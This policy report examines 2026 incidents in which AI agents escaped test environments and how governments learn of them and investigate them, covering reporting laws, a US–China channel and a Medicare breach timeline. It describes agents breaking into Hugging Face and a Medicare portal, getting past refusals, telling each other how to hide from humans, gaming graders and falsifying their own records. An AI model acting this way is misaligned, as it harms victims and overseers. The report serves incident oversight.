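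Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). These accounts do not mention the incident channel starting work or either side sending an alert through it.

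Experts disagree about what would trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more alerts. Most of the break-ins of 2026 would have met it if the victim had been in the other country, while few, if any, would have met Chan's.

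The line would probably be most useful for explaining an incident that looks like an attack. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in Shanghai and disables a Chicago hospital's booking system. American investigators trace the traffic to China and have good reason to suspect the Chinese government. Beijing could promptly use the line to identify the developer, confirm that the test has stopped and list the addresses the agent used. The hospital could then block those addresses, and American officials would have a reason to wait before retaliating.

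They would also have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. If the developer had released the model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, CAISI could help by recreating the test and seeing whether the agent tended to escape. Repeated escapes without instructions would make Beijing's explanation more plausible, though they would not prove that the original escape was accidental. Chinese researchers would find it harder to check an American explanation, because most leading American models are available only through their developers' services.

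Mistrust could also discourage either side from sending a message. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, and China called the accusation groundless. An American official might hesitate to tell Beijing exactly how a new model escaped from its test environment. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Supporters can reply that governments need such a channel most when they distrust each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

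A direct channel between two governments does not help a third country. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI eventually told the government by emailing a public inbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have carried that warning. Supporters of such a channel can fairly reply that developers in these two countries make the most powerful models, and that two governments can agree faster than twenty.

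Other governments could copy the arrangement, but linking each of the Network's ten members directly to every other member would take 45 lines, compared with ten through a shared hub. Each of the 45 might also have its own threshold and security rules.

### Older duties to warn other countries

Governments already have legal duties to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Both duties are more precise than anything Washington and Beijing have published about AI, but governments have a poor record of fulfilling either when they prefer not to report.

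The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Soviet officials had still said nothing in public about the accident two days later, when workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive material from it. Under the convention, a country must warn others of an accident if radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another country's radiation safety. It must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each member names a contact point that must be available around the clock.

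The International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005, cover a wider range of events. Every country has a national focal point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time. When officials learn of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. For other events, officials answer four questions:

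- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
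| Trigger | A release that could affect another country's radiation safety | An event that may be an international health emergency | "Incidents", so far undefined |
| Deadline | Immediately | 24 hours after assessment | None published |
| Recipient | Countries at risk and the IAEA | The WHO | The other government |
| If a government stays silent | No fine; other members may start a legal dispute | The WHO can act on other reports and ask for confirmation | Nothing published |

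The difference in triggers matters for AI agents. When OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, the effects crossed a border but caused little damage, so a test modelled on the nuclear convention would probably not have required a warning. A test modelled on the health regulations probably would have, because the event was unusual and agents that could take over one foreign website could plausibly take over others. Officials could reach that conclusion without estimating the harm, which is an advantage in the first days of an incident, when nobody knows the full damage.

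Neither duty carries a fine for failing to report. Members of the nuclear convention can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country may opt out of those procedures when it joins. In practice, other countries rely on their own monitoring equipment. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, and French experts traced it to a region between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied that any of its facilities had had an accident, and no government ever notified the IAEA of one.

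An AI incident leaves no comparable trail in the air. A victim may notice the intruder, as Hugging Face did, and still be unable to tell whose agent it was. The health regulations offer a more useful model because they allow the WHO to start from unofficial reports, including news articles. The WHO can then ask a government to confirm an event, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows.

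A similar rule could have helped in July. An international body could have read Hugging Face's 16 July post and asked the American government whether any developer had been running a test that matched it. OpenAI would then have had a reason to search its logs on 17 July, three days before it made the connection.

That would have worked only if the American government could get an answer from the developers. Triolo makes the same point about the US–China channel: both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A nuclear regulator can normally require a power station to provide information, whereas AI developers report to CAISI voluntarily. International duties also did not ensure prompt answers about the coronavirus. The WHO asked China about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, after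 the 24-hour deadline.

People who fear that a new AI body would take a decade can take some encouragement from the nuclear convention. Governments adopted it five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. They could move that fast because the IAEA, founded in 1957, already had staff to receive the warnings. AI has no comparable agency. A short treaty obliging governments to warn one another might be possible within a year of a sufficiently frightening incident, but an agency with inspectors would take much longer.

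A treaty on AI warnings would also need focal points that understand the events they assess. A cyber agency could take the calls, but to judge whether an AI agent's behaviour was unusual, it would have to know how similar models behave in tests. The institutes are the obvious government bodies to ask about this.

### An exchange run by industry

Companies can share information about AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that its backers want companies to report security incidents and near misses in confidence and analyse them together. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software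 projects, said companies now often investigate such incidents internally, so others learn nothing from them.

The draft emphasises learning over blame or enforcement. Companies would notify affected organisations promptly, and reviews would cover the model, its safeguards, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to reuse. This would suit agent incidents better than the usual cyber alert. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that when a model uses access it should never have had, there may be no patch to issue. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through.

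OpenAI had information of this kind on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. A confidential report that day could have warned other companies to check theirs, and an outside reviewer might have asked whether testing should resume on 7 July. But the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so the exchange would have had less than a week to make a difference. OpenAI would also have had to decide that an event inside its own systems was worth reporting.

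Industry has some experience with such arrangements. American banks have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks through a shared centre since 1999. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. SAFE would be open to a much wider group, including companies that run agents on other developers' models.

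Leading developers have also supported closer cooperation with governments. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August open letter in which they ask governments to strengthen channels for sharing threat intelligence. They also ask frontier developers to give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents. Such access could have helped Hugging Face in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack.

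Supporters of an exchange can also cite a July 2026 survey of security experts. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked information and incident sharing sixth in cost-effectiveness and second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. Only one other subject, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, was in the top ten on both lists.

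The researchers collected possible priorities through interviews. At a workshop, 14 participants from industry, government and civil society then refined the options and scored them. The importance ranking uses the average of the experts' ratings. The cost-effectiveness ranking weighs importance against the effort required and how much others were already doing. Seven more experts judged the practical difficulty. "Cost" in this ranking includes the trouble of coordinating many organisations as well as money. An online library of security advice came first for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance.

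The survey is decent evidence that specialists care about incident sharing, but so few people did the scoring that one or two different participants could have changed the order. It also doesn't favour an industry-run exchange over the alternatives. The priority the experts ranked was a set of trusted systems for sharing reports across AI companies, the wider industry and government, which could equally describe an institute-led hub.

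Three of the survey's twelve authors work for Irregular, the security company whose misconfigured test environment let models reach the internet. They disclose that several recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, although incident sharing is not among the examples they list. RAND, a research institute that employed several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

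Commercial interest is a more serious problem for SAFE. Nvidia sells chips to many of the developers whose failures the exchange would study, and members could be tempted to leave out details that might frighten customers or help a rival. SAFE's backers have drafted a principle of independent governance, under which no single vendor could control the findings. That would stop one company from suppressing a report, but it wouldn't help if most members preferred to keep quiet about the same weakness. Confidentiality could also mean that governments never hear about a dangerous near miss unless a separate law requires the developer to tell them.

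An exchange would therefore benefit from having an institute check its members' reports. If a developer reported that a faulty setting had let an agent escape, the other members could not check the claim themselves, since they could not run a rival's unreleased model. An institute with access to several developers' models could repeat the test on each one. In AISI's July incident, almost all the unsanctioned actions came from one model. Without a comparison between models, a company using a different one might have spent weeks fixing a problem it did not have, or blamed the settings for a problem in the model.

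## Whether institutes are told of incidents in time

An institute can help with an incident only after someone reports it to the institute. Supporters of an institute-led hub expect developers to report incidents, since they already work with institute staff. Supporters of cyber agencies expect the first report to come from a victim, who is more likely to know the national cyber agency. In 2026 neither route worked reliably. Developers often took weeks to notice what their agents had done, some victims noticed nothing, and most reporting laws name other recipients.

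### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Legal duties to report incidents with general-purpose AI are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its law, SB 53, a few months later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken out of a test.

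In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act does not say how many days count as undue delay, but the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI does. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines for a first report run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

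| Kind of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They have more time to report a death than a power cut, presumably because a failure in critical infrastructure can keep spreading while they write the report.

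The American state laws have fewer tiers. The table sets them beside the EU's rules and the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026.

| Rule | What developers report | Deadline | Recipient | Is the recipient an institute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Serious incidents | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | A regulator that holds the EU's seat in the Network |
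| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| California SB 53, imminent danger | The same, with a risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities | No |
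| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | CAISSI and an NSA centre | CAISSI is |

Only one of the rules here sends reports to a purely technical institute, and it is voluntary for developers. California's emergency office may, but need not, pass reports on to the federal government, and so to CAISI.

The AI Office can also hear from people other than developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. Engineers and contractors can write anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they suspect the developer has broken its duties. Anyone else can use a general complaints tool, but it excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, which include incident reporting. The owner of a website that an agent has hijacked therefore has no obvious form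 to fill in if the developer doesn't report the incident.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack met the thresholds

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, and Arnold and Llerena applied that definition to the July attack on Hugging Face. Three of its four categories require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, a death or injury after a loss of control, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

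The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Every part of the test has to apply:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to finish their test with stolen answers. They may also have simply used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did.
- **No test designed to produce the behaviour.** This part is arguably met. OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.
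- **A materially higher risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest part to show. The attack demonstrated skill, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a theft of test answers is a long way from mass injury.

California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That is a reasonable reading of the wording. But the wording also requires a developer to decide whether its model was deceptive and dangerous before it has to tell anyone, and officials would need a report to check that judgement. New York and Illinois will have the same problem in 2027, because their shorter deadlines will not apply to incidents that fall outside the definition.

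The EU's definition is broader but still concentrates on results. DLA Piper (2025) quotes Article 3(49) of the AI Act, under which a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

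None of these clearly fits the July attack. Hugging Face had rebuilt its compromised machines by 16 July, so the disruption was not irreversible, even if a platform for sharing models counts as critical infrastructure. A lawyer could argue that the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious harm to property, but the Act does not define how serious the harm must be. A breach of data protection law might infringe a fundamental right, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data.

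The Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding, and Fischer and Presta conclude that the Act arguably did not cover the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report it, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. OpenAI has also signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so the dispute over the Act's wording would matter more if one of Meta's agents broke into a European company.

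The deadlines would have made little difference in July, even if all these laws had been in force and had covered the attack. They would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. Reports would have been due by 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI had told the Commission and the public by 21 July, so most of the delay came before 20 July.

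### The Medicare breach, day by day

In Australia the developer took much longer to notice the breach and to report it. The victim was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. On 23 November 2026, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to build a timeline.

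Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. When the government announced the breach in September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contacts with other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", Information Age reported. The agent does seem to have obtained only public information from those sites, but the tabled documents suggest that its attempt to get non-public data from the health institute was less innocent than he described.

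Nobody at Services Australia noticed the Medicare breach. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity, and only then found the breach. The review covered billions of test and training runs, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August.

OpenAI then waited another four weeks. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the company formally notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI knew about the breach by then, though Altman himself may not have.

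At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs about a "security vulnerability". The company said a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or kept a way back in, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

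Services Australia's security team found the email during a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team started initial checks on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September, with help from staff who test systems by attacking them. The agency rated the impact as "low", told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the next day. On Thursday it helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco, which took place five days later.

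On Friday 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents. The staff member quoted news reports that OpenAI planned to publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Services Australia's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without the government's consent.

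At 4.24 p.m. on Saturday 19 September, someone from the minister's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. He replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on confirming the breach, limiting it and searching for further damage. The aide suggested advising the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Kate Conroy, the institute's general manager, contacted McDonald soon afterwards. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator also learned of the breach that day.

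The documents make it possible to separate OpenAI's delay from the government's.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to internal record | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to cyber agency | 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia |
| Cyber agency to AI Safety Institute | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The government |

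OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. Fischer and Presta report that it has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. OpenAI also chose to disclose its hack of the government through the inbox, though it could easily have telephoned. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the method of notification unacceptable.

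A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under an Australian 72-hour rule running from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day rule would have brought the report forward by 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery can even favour a developer that rarely checks its logs, so a reporting law probably needs a separate duty to look for incidents.

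The government's nine days look short by comparison, but they would have mattered in a more dangerous case. The agent had found a way to run instructions on a government server, and the server stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI explained how the agent had done it. Two of those days were a weekend, and the government spent the rest finding the email, checking it and deciding whom to tell.

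### What the institute could have added

Supporters of cyber agencies can point out that ASD heard about the incident four days before the institute did and contacted OpenAI the next day. An institute with no emergency team would not have checked the weakness or closed the portal any faster.

But ASD did not hear from OpenAI either. Services Australia had to tell it, and someone later had to tell the institute. According to Cyprus Mail, Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. If a cyber agency relies on victims to report intrusions, it cannot act on the ones they miss.

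Services Australia's "low" rating fairly described the data, which did not include patients' records, but it reflected little of the agent's behaviour. The agent had met repeated refusals and kept looking for a way around them. An institute would have wanted to know how often OpenAI's agents did that, which models were involved and whether the agent had visited other Australian sites. With answers on 10 September, the government could have started checking its other systems more than a week earlier.

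The institute had reason to ask about incidents, since the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* says the institute will "monitor, test and share information" on AI capabilities, risks and harms. The institute opened in early 2026, months before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, but the agency told the institute only after someone in a minister's office asked.

### Australia's planned reforms

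After the breach, the Australian government ordered a rapid review, and in November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It has not released the full review, apparently for reasons of national security. The recommendations include:

- mandatory reporting of harm or breaches caused by AI, with a deadline
- some protection from penalties for companies that report in time
- clearer rules for when government agencies must report and escalate vulnerabilities and security incidents
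- better incident procedures, security practices and knowledge of AI within government
- shutting down or isolating systems that do not need an internet connection
- possible criminal penalties for extreme breaches of the rules, and a possible offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm

The last item responds to a gap in current law. According to Information Age, the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

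According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, the review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, including of improper behaviour by models and cyber incidents involving agents. Accepting that recommendation does not commit the government to making reporting mandatory. The review also listed six possible duties for AI companies: keeping safety controls in place throughout a model's life, managing serious risks, notifying the government promptly about incidents, allowing independent assessments, publishing their safety frameworks and responding to changes in the rules. Albanese went further and said that national standards, due by the end of 2026, would require a proper form of notification, but he did not say how quickly companies would have to report. The government plans to put the legislation to parliament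 in 2027.

Under the plan, a new regulator would enforce the rules and could impose large penalties, including on companies that do not "rapidly" tell the government about cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute would independently assess models. Supporters of cyber agencies and regulators favour a similar arrangement.

But the split adds another handover, from the regulator to the institute. The government has promised to make companies notify "the government", and the regulator is the obvious recipient because it would punish late reports. Nothing announced so far guarantees the institute a copy. If the regulator receives a report on a Thursday and first checks whether the company has broken a rule, the institute could easily not hear about it until the following week, as happened in September. The clearer escalation rules for agencies could fix this, but only if they name the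 institute.

The protection for companies that report in time also needs careful wording. It would give engineers a good reason to report early, before they have all the facts. But the agent had been inside the Medicare portal 83 days before OpenAI's email, and a company in that position could still claim protection if the reporting period began only when it finished its own investigation.

### Cases that outsiders found

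OpenAI was at least the first to tell the Australian government. In other 2026 cases, outside researchers or reporters made the incident public first.

Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, the German programmers' wiki, between 11 May and 2 July. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed the events from the wiki's pages. According to ABC Color, they counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. Other news reports give totals above 15,000 and 18,000. The agents saved results, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tested ways around their own restrictions and tried to exploit flaws in the site.

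OpenAI had meant the agents only to read the website, but they found they could change it through a web request. Dnes.bg's *ИИ агенти отвлякоха германска страница, скриха се от хората*, a Bulgarian report drawing on Euronews, says the agents also shared advice on hiding from humans, and that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published. OpenAI acknowledged the incident in early September and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases.

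Nobody was in a good position to report the incident while it was happening. DseWiki was about 25 years old and largely dormant, so it had no security team to call the German cyber agency. The agents' edits were public, but a stranger who came across them would have had to work out what they were. The researchers worked this out at least two months after the edits stopped.

It is unclear whether OpenAI formally reported DseWiki to the EU. Answering questions about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* and other outlets took him to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack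 but not the wiki. Regnier's published words do not name the incident, so he may have been referring to the earlier report on the Hugging Face attack. Only the Commission or OpenAI can settle this. If OpenAI did report the wiki, the date would show whether it did so before or after the researchers went public.

It is also doubtful that the law required a report. Bas Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells AI compliance training, argued in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026) that the wiki case fell below the AI Act's reporting threshold. A day later, after Regnier's statement, he added in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that OpenAI may have filed a report it was not required to file. He is probably right on the wording of Article 3(49), since a dormant wiki is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure and nobody was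 hurt. Yet an institute would want to know about agents that teach one another to evade restrictions. The American state laws come slightly closer to covering the case, because the advice on hiding looks like deception, but a developer could still deny that it showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

In September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

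Google waited nearly two months to disclose the Gemini intrusions, which happened during a test by an outside laboratory. It disclosed them only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. It may have told the companies or an authority privately earlier. If not, an institute that relied on public information would have learned of the intrusions from a newspaper.

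By November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Even the AI Office, which has the strongest reporting law of any Network member, could not be sure it had a full list of incidents.

### What would settle the question

Legislators could require any office that receives an incident report to send the national institute a copy at once. California's emergency office may already pass reports to the federal government, and the change would require it to do so. Australia could write the rule into its 2027 legislation, before the regulator establishes its own practices. The requirement would add little work, because the developer would already have written the report. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that most of the work is done once a report exists, and that the report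 does little good in an agency that cannot act on it.

A copy of a report is useful to an institute only if it contains enough detail. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice during the emergency and a fuller report afterwards. This would suit an institute well, because it would learn from the notice that an agent was loose and could get the details its researchers need from the later report. Arnold and Llerena would also base the duty to report on what governments could learn from an incident, so that it covered unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological skills, and failures of safeguards, even without harm. Under that test, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the wiki.

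Sending more reports would add to developers' worries about trade secrets, and each additional recipient could leak a description of an unpatched flaw. Small institutes might also receive more reports than they can read. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, which would reduce the number, but an anonymous summary would not help an institute that needs to call the developer that day.

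Measuring how long notification takes would also help. Four dates are enough for most incidents: when the agent acted, when the developer realised what had happened, when the first public authority heard about it and when an institute heard about it. The table gives these dates for the main cases of 2026, with a dash where no date has been confirmed.

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer realised | First public authority heard | Institute heard |
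|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before September's disclosure | — | — |
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 19 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from the victim | — |
| Gemini intrusions | About two months before 18 September | — | — | — |

Only the Medicare row is complete, and those dates are public because a senator asked for the documents. Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay. If governments published the same dates for every reported incident, with names removed where necessary, a year or two of figures would show which steps take the longest.

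The figures could support either side. If developers usually discover incidents first and institutes hear of them within a day or so, the institutes could reasonably receive the first report. If victims and outside researchers discover most incidents, a reporting duty on developers would matter less, and it would be better to send reports to the body those people already contact, usually a cyber agency. If most of the delay comes before anyone notices the incident, as in the Medicare case, moving the hub to another body would save only a few days, while better monitoring by developers would save much more.

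Governments do not need new laws to test how quickly their offices pass on a warning. An agency could have someone send a mock report to its public inbox in the early hours of a weekday morning and record when the institute calls.

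## Whether institutes can investigate an incident

An institute that hears about an incident in time still has to find out why the agent acted as it did. Supporters of an institute-led hub regard this kind of analysis as the institutes' main strength. Sceptics reply that it requires records the institutes do not have, most of which belong to American companies.

In 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation, Britain's AISI investigated an incident in its own tests, and the European Commission used its legal powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

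### What an investigation needs

Investigators first need the record of what happened, which is also the easiest evidence to lose. An agent's transcript lists its actions and, for many models, the reasoning it wrote out before taking them. The developer stores these transcripts and may routinely delete them. A foreign institute can ask the developer to keep them but usually can't require it to. The institute can more easily get logs from a victim in its own country, but these show only what the agent did on the victim's machines.

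Investigators also need access to the model to test their explanations. The British institute's agreements with American developers mostly concern models close to release and might not cover a research prototype.

Distance matters least for staff who can interpret agents' behaviour, since a researcher in London can read a transcript from San Francisco as well as a researcher there can. But a small institute might not be able to spare anyone for several weeks.

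An institute's independence is harder to judge. A foreign institute has the advantage of having no national company to protect, whereas the mandate of the American centre, CAISI, includes guarding American developers against foreign regulation. But the foreign institute will want to test the next model from the company it is investigating, and it needs that company's consent to do so.

The last requirement is the power to compel a developer to hand over something it would rather withhold. Among the institutes, the EU AI Office has this power itself, while in South Korea the minister has it. An advisory institute investigating a foreign developer therefore has its staff and a fair degree of independence, but for everything else it depends on what the developer agrees to provide.

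### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. The researchers estimate that this access was worth about $400,000, or 4% of what the American institute receives in a year.

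They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement left out three subjects that METR had earlier said such an inquiry might cover: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how well the company responded. These omissions are serious because *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists evaluating safety measures among the main uses of incident information, and a government would probably ask about the safeguards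 first.

OpenAI gave the researchers more data over time. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They checked how complete the data was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

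This work explained the attack in a way that Hugging Face could not have done from its own logs. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that could not be completed as set, a flaw that the test's developers estimate affects 30 to 40% of its targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the software that graded them, and this search led to the attack. They seem to have sought information about the grader more than stolen answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

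The researchers also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious trials. As far as the researchers could tell, the false entries were meant to mislead the automatic grader rather than people. Future investigators will still have to check whether a transcript is accurate before relying on it.

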